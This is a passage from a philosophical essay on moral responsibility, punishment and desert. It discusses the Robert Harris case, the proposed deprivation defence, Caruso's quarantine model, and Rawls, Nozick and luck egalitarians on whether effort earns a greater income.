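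Jurkovic (2016), in *A Tectonic Theory of Moral Responsibility*, also accepts that blame is often unfair but denies that this justifies abolishing it. He thinks judgements of responsibility treat everyone who counts as an agent too much alike. He therefore proposes to judge people in two steps. We would first ask whether someone has a normal degree of self-control, and then consider what in their life they could not control, which might reduce or remove their responsibility. The first step would keep Dennett's threshold, and the second would account for differences among the people above it.

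To apply this approach to Louise, we would ask how much harder it was for her to object than for Karen. If she had much less confidence and had never seen an objection succeed, she might deserve only a little blame. Waller would ask why she deserves even that. A third woman, Laura, might have all of Karen's advantages and still say nothing. On the reduced-blame view, she would deserve more blame than Louise. But Waller would say that something must also explain why Laura did not use her advantages, and that she did not ultimately control that either.

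This reply may be right, but it no longer depends on comparing people who had unequal starts. If Karen had kept quiet too, and we blamed both women equally, neither could complain of being treated worse than the other. Waller would still think the blame unfair, because their characters came from causes they did not control. He himself says that the comparative argument is another way of presenting the basic argument against moral responsibility, which Galen Strawson also defends.

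Unequal advantages are therefore a good reason to blame some people less than others, particularly when the blame causes serious harm. In the cash box case, Mark seems to deserve less blame than Anna if stealing was harder for him to avoid. But to conclude that Anna deserves no blame either, Waller has to rely on the claim that nobody ultimately controls the sources of their own character, which would apply to her just as much if Mark had grown up in the same home.

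## Punishing people who grew up deprived

In July 1978 Robert Harris, who was 25, and his younger brother Daniel wanted a car to use in a bank robbery. They found two sixteen-year-olds, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, eating lunch in a car outside a fast-food restaurant. Harris made them drive to a canyon in San Diego County, promised not to hurt them and told them to walk away. Then he shot them both dead. About fifteen minutes later he ate the rest of their lunch and laughed at his brother for feeling sick. On death row he was so unpopular that other prisoners planned a party for the day of his execution.

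*La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (Watson, 2012), a French translation of a 1987 essay, sets this crime beside Harris's childhood, which his sister Barbara described to a reporter. He was born more than two months early, after his father kicked his pregnant mother. His father beat the children and sexually abused the daughters. His mother came to blame him for her troubles, and hit him or pushed him away when he tried to touch her. He had a learning disability and a speech problem, but the family had no money for treatment. At about fourteen he was sent to a federal youth prison for stealing a car, and there he was raped several times and twice slashed his wrists. Barbara remembered a gentle boy who cried when Bambi's mother died, but by the time he was a man, he tortured animals for fun.

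Most people feel differently about Harris once they know this, but it is harder to say how, if at all, it bears on his guilt or on what the state should do with him.

### What Harris's childhood changes

Watson points out that Harris's history explains his cruelty without casting doubt on it. His lack of moral feeling was already obvious from the murders, without the history. If that lack were enough to excuse him, it would also excuse an equally vicious killer from a happy home.

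A hard determinist can say that Harris's history shows how outside causes made him what he was. Watson doubts that this explains why people's feelings change. They become ambivalent about Harris but still condemn him. Their reaction to his becoming a murderer is closer to "no wonder" than to "it had to happen". Harris was one of nine children, and according to Barbara most of the others managed fairly normal lives, though their parents treated him worst.

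Watson offers two explanations of the ambivalence. One is that Harris was a victim who went on to victimize others, so pity for him as a child conflicts with anger at what he did as an adult. The other is that readers begin to wonder how they would have turned out in his place. Someone who suspects they might have become just as vicious will feel less entitled to condemn him. A libertarian about free will can accept both explanations and still hold Harris responsible, since anyone else who would have chosen badly in his circumstances would also have been to blame.

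Agule, in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*, thinks philosophers have been too quick to treat the case of the murderer Robert Harris as a puzzle about responsibility. Some say his childhood matters only as evidence of damage still present when he killed. Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that he may never have had the moral education through which children learn to see themselves as responsible. Pereboom says the real source of the murders lay outside Harris, as the source of everyone's acts lies outside them. Agule observes that each of these theories should give a simple verdict once the facts are known, yet people remain uneasy about Harris whichever theory they prefer. He concludes that blame and sympathy are both fitting but in tension with each other. When California's governor, Pete Wilson, refused Harris clemency, he expressed compassion for "Robert Harris the child".

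This is a convincing account of how people feel, but a judge cannot pass an ambivalent sentence. Wilson's compassion made no difference to his decision. If a terrible childhood should affect an adult's punishment, there has to be a reason why ignoring it would make the punishment unjust.

### Three reasons for leniency

Jeppsson, in *Agency and responsibility*, a paper from 2023, reviews arguments that harsh punishment and poverty are undeserved. She finds three:

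- Nobody deserves to be punished or to be poor, because nobody has the kind of moral responsibility that desert requires.
- Poor people in particular do not deserve it, because they suffer from psychological problems that undermine their agency.
- Poor and marginalised people often face external obstacles that prevent them from acting differently.

The claim that nobody deserves punishment rests on the arguments about luck, manipulation and the sources of character. It applies as much to a murderer from a happy home as to Harris. Jeppsson thinks it belongs in philosophy seminars, not politics, because it ultimately depends on intuitions that many people reject.

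That is a reason not to build a political campaign on the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is unsound. Doubts about desert can matter even if nobody can prove them. In an earlier Swedish article, *Förtjänst och straff*, Jeppsson (2017) argued that states should stop punishing people on the grounds that they deserve it, since we cannot be sure that anyone does. An intuition that many people reject is a poor basis for proving that nobody deserves prison. But it may raise a serious doubt, and someone who wants to lock a person up for decades purely because he deserves it ought to be fairly sure that he does.

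The argument from psychological damage fits Harris much better than it fits most poor people. According to Agule, a psychiatrist told the sentencing court that Harris had antisocial personality disorder, probably because of how his family had treated him. In later proceedings, his doctors offered evidence of fetal alcohol syndrome, post-traumatic stress, childhood head injuries and brain damage. Jeppsson accepts that psychological difficulties can matter a great deal when we judge our friends or ourselves, but she thinks political arguments should not rely on them. Calling a whole group irrational or weak-willed is disrespectful, the claim is hard to prove, and it may turn people against the group instead of winning sympathy for it.

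She prefers to talk about external obstacles. Mark, for example, had nobody to borrow the rent from when he took the money from the cash box. Anyone can see this without examining his mind, and it implies nothing unflattering about him. People can also do something about it, such as setting up an emergency loan fund.

However, obstacles explain some crimes much better than others. Poverty might leave a mother with no lawful way to clothe her children, but it did not force Harris to shoot two boys who were walking away. Jeppsson acknowledges that the argument may not be enough to justify reforming criminal justice, and she would supplement it with arguments about what prevents crime and how little we know about what people deserve.

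### Whether it is condescending to speak of damage

The worry about disrespect is connected to an existing prejudice. In Biopolitical Philosophy's *Online Symposium on An Intersectional Feminist Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2022), Jeppsson discusses Michelle Ciurria's point that people tend to see members of marginalised groups as less rational than the privileged. A campaigner who argues that poor people cannot control themselves may therefore strengthen a prejudice that already harms them. Employers who believe that poor people lack self-control will not hire them, and voters who believe it may want more police in poor neighbourhoods.

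Stephen Morse, an American law professor, has a similar worry about letting defendants use poverty as an excuse. According to Lambert in *A Way Out of the "Rotten Social Background" Stalemate*, Morse fears that this would mark the poor as "less than full moral agents". Morse also expects that the government would then interfere more in people's lives to protect potential victims, who are often poor themselves.

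However, denying that someone has been damaged can be unjust too. Delgado (1985), in *Rotten Social Background*, suggests that it may be wrong to punish a person who never had enough opportunity to become an autonomous adult. If Harris had brain damage that made it harder for him to control himself, a court would not have helped him by ignoring the evidence to avoid insulting him. Similarly, pretending that neglect did not harm the children who spent their early years in Romanian institutions would not help them.

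Much of the conflict disappears if the claim is about a person rather than a class. Research on childhood gives little support to the idea that poor people in general lack self-control, so saying so is both insulting and careless. But a medical report on one defendant relies on evidence about him and implies nothing about his neighbours or siblings.

Morton offers another way to avoid condescension. She describes poverty as a situation that would undermine any reasonable person's planning, which places the fault in the situation rather than the person. This works well for someone who is poor now. It helps less with damage that persists after the situation has improved, and a defendant with such damage may need the court to hear about it.

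### The proposed defence of severe deprivation

David Bazelon, a federal judge in Washington, made the idea that deprivation should be a defence in criminal law well known. In a 1973 dissent in *United States v. Alexander*, he argued that courts should consider a life of severe deprivation when they assess a defendant's guilt. The trial judge had called such a life a "rotten social background", and the phrase became the name of the defence. Bazelon later wrote that it was unjust to leave people in dehumanising conditions and then order them to "Behave—or else!" He hoped that if courts recognised society's share of the responsibility, governments would do more about poverty. He suggested starting with a guaranteed income for every family.

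Delgado examines what form a deprivation defence might take. Some existing defences, such as insanity and duress, imply that the defendant could not fairly be blamed. Others, such as diplomatic immunity, rest on some other good reason not to punish people who may be entirely to blame. Delgado thinks deprivation fits more easily with the first kind, but he discusses both.

A lawyer could argue that a deprived defendant is not to blame because conditions beyond his control left him without a free choice. A lawyer who accepted that he was to blame might appeal instead to the social contract, the idea that people owe obedience to the law in return for the benefits of living in society. A man who has had terrible schools, no work and no police protection has received few of these benefits, so it is fair to question whether he owes society a debt that he must pay in prison.

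One reply is that people who suffer injustice should use lawful means to end it. Delgado answers that this takes education, money and power, which the poorest people lack. His answer is strongest when the victim of the crime is the state or someone who profits from the injustice. It is much weaker when a poor man robs his equally poor neighbour, who did nothing to deprive him of decent schools.

Delgado also quotes the criminologist Norval Morris, who wrote in 1968 that a bad social background is more likely to lead to crime than psychosis is. Since courts sometimes excuse people with psychosis, it may seem inconsistent not to excuse people with terrible childhoods.

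In *Severe Environmental Deprivation (aka RSB)*, Morse (2011) calls severe deprivation a tragedy but denies that it should be a defence, because a cause of crime, however powerful, is not in itself an excuse. A psychotic man who kills because he believes his neighbour is a demon has an excuse because he has lost touch with reality, whether a virus, a bad childhood or chance produced the psychosis. A spoilt man's arrogance also has causes in his childhood, but few people would excuse him for it.

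A hard determinist will reply that causes do excuse people if they go back to something the person did not choose. But this would excuse the spoilt man as well, so it does not help Bazelon and Delgado justify a special defence for people who grew up deprived. To justify one, a lawyer has to show that deprivation does something to people that other causes of crime do not, such as impairing their judgement or leaving them with no decent alternative. Morse accepts that conditions like these can excuse people, whatever caused them.

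No court or legislature has adopted the defence. Lambert suggests this is because American voters became less willing to believe that governments could fix poverty, politicians feared looking soft on crime, and a defence based on society's responsibility does not fit a legal system built around individual responsibility.

### Diminished responsibility

Agency comes in degrees, which a verdict of guilty or not guilty cannot reflect. Some legal systems soften this with a partial defence. In England, diminished responsibility reduces murder to manslaughter. Since Parliament revised the law in 2009, the defence has required an abnormality of mental functioning that comes from a recognised medical condition and helps to explain the killing. The abnormality must also have substantially impaired the killer's ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or control himself. Judges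 must sentence murderers to life imprisonment but can choose a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

A deprived childhood does not meet these conditions by itself, but brain damage or post-traumatic stress resulting from it might. The law therefore treats a deprived childhood much as Morse recommends. The childhood may explain an impairment, but the impairment counts regardless of its cause. Other places are stricter. Delgado notes that a 1982 amendment to California's penal code ruled out any defence of diminished capacity or diminished responsibility.

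Morse would extend partial excuses to all crimes. Lambert explains that Morse wants one general verdict, "guilty but partially responsible", for defendants whose rationality was impaired at the time of the crime or who faced a hard choice. Morse denies that poverty qualifies unless it made the defendant less rational when he committed the crime. Lambert thinks it sometimes does, and cites research suggesting that money worries use up people's attention.

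If this research were solid, it would meet Morse's condition without implying anything is wrong with poor people, because anyone short of money would be affected. But the results have been inconsistent, and even a real effect would not help someone like Harris, whose worst deprivation was in childhood. Lambert's proposal makes good sense for a defendant with direct evidence of impairment, but it is still too speculative as a way for courts to take account of poverty in general.

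Partial excuses also complicate sentencing. Poor self-control can make someone less to blame for an assault but more likely to commit another. The reduced blame is a reason for a shorter sentence, but the danger might justify a longer one.

### Less blame without less responsibility

Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, gives the example of a poor single parent who steals clothes from a supermarket for her children. Many people feel uneasy about punishing her. Bazelon's followers would say deprivation made her less responsible, but she may have known exactly what she was doing and been in full control of herself.

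In *Punishment and Justice*, Holroyd (2010) argues that deprivation can make people less blameworthy without making them less responsible. She considers a person's reasons for acting in a given situation and leaves their life history aside. For example, a mother who steals clothes because her children need them has a much better reason than someone who steals the same clothes to sell for beer money, so she deserves less blame, even if both are equally capable of obeying the law. Holroyd thinks a just system must keep punishment in proportion to blame, and that it cannot do this while some citizens live in deprivation.

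Like Jeppsson's argument from obstacles, this one does not imply that the poor are defective. It also has the same limits. If the mother later found a good job and stole a coat she could easily have bought, her earlier poverty would not give her a better reason for stealing it.

Duff himself concludes instead that the state may lack the standing to punish people it has treated unjustly, a view Holroyd sets out in order to criticise. We would not accept a lecture on honesty from a persistent liar, even if we had told a lie. Similarly, a state that fails to respect some of its citizens, or excludes them from its political and economic life, is in no position to demand that they answer for disrespecting others. Duff accepts that what they did may still be morally wrong.

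The comparison gives a neglectful state good reason not to be self-righteous, but a weaker reason to leave offenders alone. A persistent liar can still be right to stop somebody from cheating an old woman out of her savings. Many victims of crime are as deprived as the people who harm them, so a state that stopped prosecuting deprived offenders would also be failing to protect people it had already neglected.

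*Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros, 2020) makes the state's involvement look more serious than hypocrisy, because social decisions help to determine who commits crimes. Tadros cites research by the historian Elizabeth Hinton on young offenders in the United States in the 1970s. Officials tended to offer rehabilitation to white offenders and to lock up black ones, and imprisonment probably led some of those imprisoned to commit more crimes later. Tadros, a compatibilist, thinks they were responsible for the later crimes. But he also thinks the decision to imprison them was unjust, partly because it made them more likely to do wrong.

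To explain this, Tadros imagines two very similar boys, Billy and Bobby, who start at a new school when they are seven. Their teacher happens to seat Billy next to Jack and Bobby next to John. Jack becomes Billy's best friend and, when they are twenty, talks him into seriously assaulting someone. If the teacher had seated the boys the other way round, Bobby would have committed the assault. Tadros holds that Billy is responsible for what he did. But even if nobody ever caught or punished Billy, his parents would have good reason to wish, for his sake, that he had sat next to John, because being guilty of a serious wrong is bad for the guilty person.

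If so, a society that exposes some children to far more bad influences than others has already given them less than their fair share of something that matters. Tadros concludes that, other things being equal, justice gives us a reason to direct more resources to wrongdoers than to people who have done no wrong. He admits that this is strongly counterintuitive, and other considerations may outweigh this reason. Still, it suggests that the state could owe something to a man like Harris even if he was fully responsible for the murders.

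### The quarantine model

While these proposals would all adjust punishment for some offenders, Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso would replace it altogether. They reject retributivism, the view that offenders should be punished because they deserve to be, so they need another justification for keeping dangerous people away from the public.

Pereboom compares detaining dangerous people to quarantining people with infectious diseases. Someone who catches a deadly infection may have done nothing wrong, but we can still quarantine them to protect others. In the same way, the state may detain a man who is likely to kill again without claiming that he deserves to suffer. And because people in quarantine are not to blame, we owe them decent conditions and whatever treatment might let them go home sooner.

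In *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, Caruso sets out when the state may limit someone's liberty. The state must be acting in self-defence or in defence of others. The person it restrains must be the source of the danger, and the restraint must match the danger he poses. The state must also choose the least restrictive measure that will work. An HIV carrier who takes precautions should therefore stay free, but "Typhoid Mary", a cook who carried typhoid and refused to wash her hands or change jobs, could be quarantined.

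These conditions are stricter than those of a theory that justifies punishment by its good effects. Such a theory might allow officials to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, but Caruso's does not, because the man is not the source of the danger. His theory also does not allow the state to detain someone just to frighten others into obeying the law. Detainees would lose their liberty but keep their other rights, including the right to vote, study, receive health care and phone their families.

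The comparison with quarantine leaves out prevention, which Caruso makes a priority along with social justice. Public health officials isolate the sick, but they also clean up the water that makes people ill. In Harris's case, prevention might have meant protecting his mother from his father, paying for speech therapy and keeping Harris out of a brutal prison at fourteen. Any of these could have helped him, and perhaps saved two lives. A retributivist can support the same measures, but for Caruso they are the main response to crime and detention is a last resort.

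### Detention without a fixed end

Caruso's most persistent critic is Michael Corrado, who is also sceptical about free will. Corrado thinks people need protection from the state as well as from criminals. He would let the state use force only against people who have broken a law, and only up to a limit that legislators set in advance in proportion to the harm. He objects that a man who remains dangerous could stay locked up for ever under a quarantine model.

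Caruso accepts that this could happen, but expects it to be rare. He proposes a normal maximum of about twenty years, after which the state could hold someone only by regularly proving that he was still a serious threat. Norway has a similar arrangement. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011, received a sentence of 21 years, which the state can extend by five years at a time for as long as he is dangerous.

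Caruso adds that fixed sentences have not given Americans much protection. One in seven people in US prisons is serving a life sentence or one too long to outlive. He also cites a 2016 study by the Brennan Center for Justice, which estimated how many prisoners could be somewhere else with little risk to the public:

| Group | Prisoners | Share of all prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly non-violent offenders better suited to treatment, community service or probation | 364,000 | 25% |
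| People who have already served long sentences and could safely leave | 212,000 | 14% |
| Total | 576,000 | 39% |

These figures are a strong criticism of American prisons but a weaker reply to Corrado, who also calls the present system deplorable and denies that it follows his principles. It would be fairer to compare both proposals as intended, or both as ordinary politicians would probably run them.

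Caruso's maximum term of detention also does not follow from self-defence. If a man is as dangerous after twenty years as he was after nineteen, the public has the same reason to detain him. The maximum is a sensible safeguard against officials who exaggerate danger or neglect rehabilitation, but the need for it supports Corrado's point that the appeal to danger does not set an adequate limit by itself.

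### Detention before any crime

If danger justifies detention, it is not obvious why the state should wait for a crime. A young man with Harris's history might seem dangerous enough to detain before he commits one. This should particularly worry anyone concerned about deprived people, because officials would probably use childhood neglect and poverty to decide whom to detain.

Caruso replies that states would misuse such a power, that screening people for violent tendencies would be invasive, and that the available methods are unreliable. To see how serious the last problem is, suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a serious violent crime, and that a test is right about 90% of those who will and 90% of those who won't.

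| | Test says dangerous | Test says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Will commit a violent crime | 900 | 100 |
| Will not | 9,900 | 89,100 |

The test would pick out 10,800 people, and eleven out of every twelve would be harmless. No method of predicting violence from childhood is nearly this accurate, so mistakes would be more common in practice.

Caruso therefore wants to presume people harmless until they commit a crime, much as courts presume them innocent. He allows exceptions in extreme cases. In one of his examples, someone has given a man a drug that has no antidote and makes it virtually certain he will murder somebody within the week. Almost everyone, including retributivists, would detain him until the drug wore off, even though he has done nothing to deserve it. In more realistic cases, the evidence of danger is often itself a crime, as when someone posts a video of his plan to shoot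 people at a school.

Better tests would weaken the part of this reply that depends on false alarms, but they would not make it safe to trust governments with the power. Caruso also thinks that competent people have a claim to be left free to change their minds. This is consistent with his denial that people have the free will needed to deserve blame, because he accepts that most of them can respond to reasons.

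### Whether quarantine respects anyone

Comparing criminals to carriers of disease may seem to treat them as objects to manage instead of people to reason with. Caruso answers that an offender's ability to respond to reasons still matters in his model, because it affects how dangerous the offender is, how to prevent him from reoffending and what sort of rehabilitation might work. Staff can ask a competent offender why he did what he did, and expect him to think about the answer.

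Caruso returned to these questions this year in *How to Live Well without Free Will*, arguing that people can give up belief in free will without becoming passive about wrongdoing. He thinks giving up the belief would free them from moral anger and let them respond to harm with more compassion, while keeping forward-looking kinds of responsibility. Carroll (2026) interviewed him about the book in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* and explained that Caruso is not against enforcing the law, but cares why and how the state enforces it.

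This answer works well for offenders, who can hardly complain of disrespect if officials reason with them, keep them in decent conditions and let them vote. Victims may be harder to satisfy. In *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, McCormick (2023) discusses both respect for victims and the problem of detention before a crime. A woman might poison her rich uncle for his money when she has no other rich relatives and everyone agrees that she will never hurt anybody again. Caruso's principles seem to give the state no reason to detain her, and they do not allow it to make an example of her.

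This would look to the uncle's widow as though his death did not matter. The state could publicly condemn the murder, take back the money and support the family, but it could not imprison the murderer on the ground that she deserved it. A sceptic about desert can accept this, and say that years in prison would add one more person's suffering without helping the uncle. The risk to future victims is more troubling, because some people might be more tempted to kill if they knew that a murderer could go free by proving that she was no longer a threat.

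### Two robbers with different childhoods

Suppose Simon and Lee, both 24, each rob a shop with a knife and cut the owner's hand. Simon grew up in a comfortable and affectionate family. Lee's parents neglected and beat him, he left school at fifteen, and he is out of work. Both know that what they are doing is wrong.

| View | Simon | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Bazelon and Delgado | Ordinary punishment | Severe deprivation might excuse him or reduce his punishment |
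| Morse | Ordinary punishment | The same, unless his reasoning was impaired or he faced a hard choice |
| Holroyd | Punishment in proportion to blame | Less blame if poverty gave him a better reason to steal |
| Duff | The state can call him to account | The state may lack the standing to do so |
| Jeppsson | We cannot know what punishment he deserves | The same, and the obstacles he faced also count in his favour |
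| Caruso | Deserves no punishment, and the state may detain him only if he is dangerous | The same |

Caruso's rule applies equally to both men, but it could lead to the opposite result from the other views. If Lee's childhood left him with a violent temper and he has no home or job to return to, he may well be more likely to rob someone again. The state might then detain him longer than Simon, for reasons that go back to what his parents did. Caruso would first look for something less restrictive, such as housing, treatment and help finding work, and Lee would have a strong claim to these. But if they failed, Lee would lose more of his freedom than Simon because he had worse luck. Detention would be just as much of a burden if it were called protection instead of punishment, so the state would owe Lee good conditions and a serious effort to help him leave.

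Suppose that Lee had recovered from his childhood by the time he was 24. He is calm, has a well-paid job and robbed the shop for excitement, as Simon did. Morse and Holroyd would then see no reason to treat the two men differently. The argument that nobody deserves punishment would still apply to Lee, but it would apply equally to Simon. Duff might still object to the state punishing Lee if it had failed him as a child, though this complaint about the state would not excuse the robbery.

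A court therefore has good reason to hear about Lee's childhood, because the evidence may reveal an impairment or obstacle that it would otherwise miss. A shorter sentence for the childhood alone is much harder to justify. Harris's possible brain damage was a reason to blame him less, but he was plainly too dangerous to release. Caruso's principles would have allowed California to keep him in prison to protect other people, but not to sentence him to death if prison was enough to protect them.

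## Whether effort earns a greater share

Many people accept that nobody deserves to be born rich or talented, but think hard work is different because anyone can choose to make an effort. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) doubts that effort is independent of luck. He writes that even the willingness to try depends on "happy family and social circumstances".

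Rawls compares ways of organising an economy. In one, the law lets anyone apply for any job, but rich children go to better schools. In another, children with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their class. Rawls prefers the second but thinks it still lets income depend on a "natural lottery" of talent. He also thinks no society can fully achieve these equal prospects while children grow up in families, because families influence how hard children try.

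### From effort to earnings

Suppose Elena and Tom have the same talent for electrical work and start the same training course. Both fail the first exam. Elena studies harder, passes the next time and becomes an electrician on £50,000 a year. Tom drops out and earns £20,000. Elena's parents taught her to try again after a failure, and Tom's taught him that failing was a reason to stop. Someone could use Rawls's remark to argue that Elena does not deserve her higher income:

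1. Elena earns more than Tom because she persevered and he did not.
2. She persevered because of her character, which came largely from her upbringing.
3. She did nothing to deserve that upbringing.
4. A person deserves something only if they also deserve whatever enabled them to get it.
5. So Elena does not deserve to earn more than Tom.

People who make this argument often leave out the fourth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it. This premise resembles the claim in Galen Strawson's Basic Argument that people are responsible for their acts only if they are responsible for their characters.

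Bertram (2004), in *Rawls against desert*, says that people wrongly attribute to Rawls the argument that nobody really deserves anything. Rawls does call it "problematic" to say that we deserve the character that enables us to make an effort. But he concludes for other reasons that a society should not use moral desert as its basic principle for distributing income. A singer's fees may fall because tastes change or her voice fades, but nobody thinks she has become a worse person. Even if effort deserves a reward, talented people find it easier to make an effort, and Rawls sees no way to discount their good fortune.

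Miller, in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, finds Rawls's reasons for rejecting desert unclear and suspects that some depend on disputed metaphysical claims. The point about singers does not depend on such claims, since it holds even if everyone has free will, but the point about effort is harder to separate from the free will debate.

### Whether desert needs deserved foundations

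In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) argues that the foundations of desert need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". For example, a painter can earn the right to keep her painting without having earned her talent, as long as she came by that talent without wronging anybody. Nozick was a libertarian in the political sense, and thought the state should do little more than protect people from force, fraud and theft.

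If the hidden premise were true, nobody would ever deserve anything, because every achievement depends on something the person did not earn. Nozick's readers may find this absurd, but hard determinists already believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* adds that anyone who rejects such a premise must explain in some other way why a deprived childhood sometimes seems to excuse an adult. Compatibilists can say that such a childhood may damage a person's ability to respond to reasons.

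Nozick also complains that Rawls ignores how people choose to develop their talents. He thinks Rawls's argument works only if it attributes everything important about a person to outside causes, which seems a strange basis for a theory meant to support the dignity of autonomous people.

The argument can be unflattering and still sound. We can explain why Elena persevered without denying that she studied in the evenings, made a plan and kept to it. Nozick's complaint is stronger against the step from "largely" to "entirely". Rawls says only that character depends "in good part" on early circumstances, so without the hidden premise, Elena might still deserve part of the extra money.

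Even if Elena does not deserve her extra £30,000, it does not follow that she should share it with Tom, who does not deserve it either. Nozick points out that Rawls cannot justify sharing it by saying that people should have only what they deserve, because Rawls rejects that principle. Moriarty (2002), in *Desert and Distributive Justice in A Theory of Justice*, replies that Nozick's criticisms rest on a misunderstanding of Rawls's account of desert.

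An egalitarian might fill the gap by assuming that people should have equal shares unless there is a good reason for inequality. Nozick asks why anyone should assume this. He argues that someone who chooses one cinema over the one next door does not have to justify the choice to the second owner. He accepts that governments must justify treating people differently, but says most income in a free society comes from private exchanges. Rawls can answer that those exchanges take place under rules of property and taxation, which people can change and therefore have to justify.

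### When choice is also a matter of luck

Luck egalitarians try to respect both equality and choice. They hold that inequalities are just only if they reflect people's choices, or more precisely, differences for which people are responsible. On this view, society should compensate a woman who is poor because she was born with a disability, but not one who is poor because she prefers surfing to work.

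Many luck egalitarians use Ronald Dworkin's distinction between two kinds of luck. Option luck is the result of a deliberate gamble that someone could have declined, such as buying a lottery ticket. Brute luck is the result of risks that were not deliberate gambles, such as going blind from an unforeseeable disease. The boundary is often unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% risk of losing his crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to floods. Although he chooses his gamble, losing the crop would be mostly brute luck, because his choice barely changes his chances.

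A deeper difficulty is that the choice itself may reflect luck. Tom chose to leave the course, but he did not choose the upbringing that made him give up so easily. *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* (Knight, 2006) discusses two versions of this problem. Saul Smilansky observes that a hard determinist would deny that anyone makes the kind of "genuine" choices that could justify inequality. Samuel Scheffler thinks luck egalitarianism gives choice so much weight that it is attractive only if choices stand apart from ordinary causes, as libertarians about free will believe. If compatibilism is true, he thinks, choice is one factor among many, and choosing wisely is a skill that some people have more of than others.

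Knight replies that luck egalitarians do not need to take sides on free will. He defines luck as whatever a person is not responsible for, and leaves the correct theory of responsibility to determine what that includes. If hard determinism is true, nobody is responsible for being worse off, so luck egalitarians should compensate everyone who is, and would recommend the same distribution as people who want equal outcomes. If people are responsible for some of their choices, luck egalitarians can take this into account, whereas those who always want equal outcomes cannot. Knight adds that being bad at choosing is itself a disadvantage, which calls for compensation unless the person is responsible for it.

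This reply shows that luck egalitarianism is consistent with any view of free will, but a government cannot use the theory to work out what to do about Tom until someone decides how responsible he is.

### Dividing Elena's and Tom's incomes

To see how much depends on this, suppose that Elena and Tom are the whole society, and that their incomes add up to £70,000 however they are divided. A luck egalitarian could reach any of these results:

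| Reading | Elena pays Tom | Elena has | Tom has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilist: Tom is fully responsible for giving up | £0 | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| Compatibilist: Tom is responsible for only half of the gap | £7,500 | £42,500 | £27,500 |
| Hard determinist: Tom is responsible for none of it | £15,000 | £35,000 | £35,000 |

Compatibilism alone does not settle what Tom should receive, because that also depends on how hard it was for him to persevere and whether he was responsible for finding it hard. The comparative claim about practical agency therefore affects the result. Early experience can shape perseverance, but nobody could measure its effect on one man precisely enough to justify the figure of one half.

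Knight accepts that nobody knows which view of free will is true, and proposes that a committee of specialists estimate how likely each one is. The government would then weight what each view implies by its estimated likelihood. If the committee treated hard determinism, compatibilism and libertarianism as equally likely, and thought Tom fully responsible under the last two, Elena would owe him a third of £15,000, or £5,000. If it instead used the shares of philosophers who favoured each view in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, counting "no free will" as hard determinism, she would owe him about £1,900.

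Knight thinks specialists would at least guess better than voters. But Tom might reasonably object to losing more than £3,000 because compatibilism is popular in philosophy departments. The method is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it depends on probabilities that nobody knows how to establish.

The table also includes only money. *Clashing intuitions about free will and justice* (Pincione, 2018) explains that luck egalitarians treat leisure as a good too. If Elena works longer hours than Tom, equal incomes would leave her worse off overall. Even a hard determinist who wants equal outcomes should therefore let her keep some extra income, as compensation for lost free time rather than a reward for better character.

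Scheffler has another objection to luck egalitarianism that does not depend on free will. Pincione illustrates it with Paul, who needs urgent surgery because of his own foolishness. Most people think a surgeon should operate even if Paul is fully responsible for his injuries. G. A. Cohen, a luck egalitarian, answers that we also owe one another basic help as members of a community. Pincione thinks adding this second principle is arbitrary. But people often have more than one reason to help, and it would be stranger to let Paul die because justice did not require an operation.

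### Why people can deserve prison but not pay

Many political philosophers deny that people deserve their incomes but believe that criminals deserve punishment. Moriarty (2003), in *Against the Asymmetry of Desert*, finds this strange. If people should get the punishment they deserve, he argues, it seems they should also get the income they deserve. He rejects four possible justifications for the difference, though he allows that someone might find a better one.

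Rawls thinks it is misleading to treat income and punishment as opposites. The criminal law enforces duties such as not injuring people, so in a just society those it punishes have normally done something wrong. Differences in pay serve purposes such as covering the cost of training and attracting people to jobs where society needs them, rather than rewarding virtue.

Whether this difference is defensible depends on why someone denies that people deserve their incomes. If they deny it because pay depends on supply and demand, they can still consistently believe that criminals deserve punishment, because murder does not become less wrong when more people commit it. But if they deny it because effort comes from upbringing, the same reasoning applies to crime. Someone who says that Elena deserves no credit for persevering, because her parents taught her to, cannot easily say that Robert Harris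 deserved to die regardless of what his parents did to him.

In *Desert*, Hurka (2014) responds to Scheffler's defence of Rawls. Scheffler argues that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person. He says this suits punishment, but whether someone's share of resources is just also depends on facts about other people. The contrast seems too sharp. If two burglars commit identical crimes and one gets twice the sentence, he can complain that he was treated worse than the other. Some accounts of desert also make it depend on how people's merits compare.

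Smilansky offers his own defence of the difference, which Moriarty rejects in *Smilansky, Arneson, and the Asymmetry of Desert* (2013). Drawing on Richard Arneson, Moriarty instead suggests a justification based on consequences, but thinks it still leaves desert an important role in deciding who gets what. In *Desert-Based Justice* (2018), he reports that desert is "making a comeback" in theories of distributive justice. Hard determinists have no asymmetry to defend because they reject both deserved pay and deserved punishment.

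### Whether everything is privilege

Similar arguments appear in popular debates about privilege. Why Evolution Is True's *Free will and "privilege"* (2018) quotes a *Guardian* column in which Oliver Burkeman compares Donald Trump's son Eric with someone who grows up poor and scrimps to get through college. Burkeman argues that the poorer person owes their success to luck just as much as Eric Trump does, because they were lucky to be the kind of person who could work that hard. He quotes Galen Strawson's phrase "Luck swallows everything." On this view, being white, male or rich are only some of the many kinds of luck. Burkeman wants to end racism and sexism, but thinks "accidents of birth" would still account for everything afterwards.

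If every cause of success is ultimately unchosen, Burkeman is right that neither Eric Trump nor the other student can claim ultimate credit, but they could still have had unequal advantages. Trump could have failed several times and still been rich, whereas one serious illness might have ended the other student's education. Racism is also objectionable for a special reason, because an employer who rejects someone for their race wrongs them, whereas being born with a better memory wrongs nobody.

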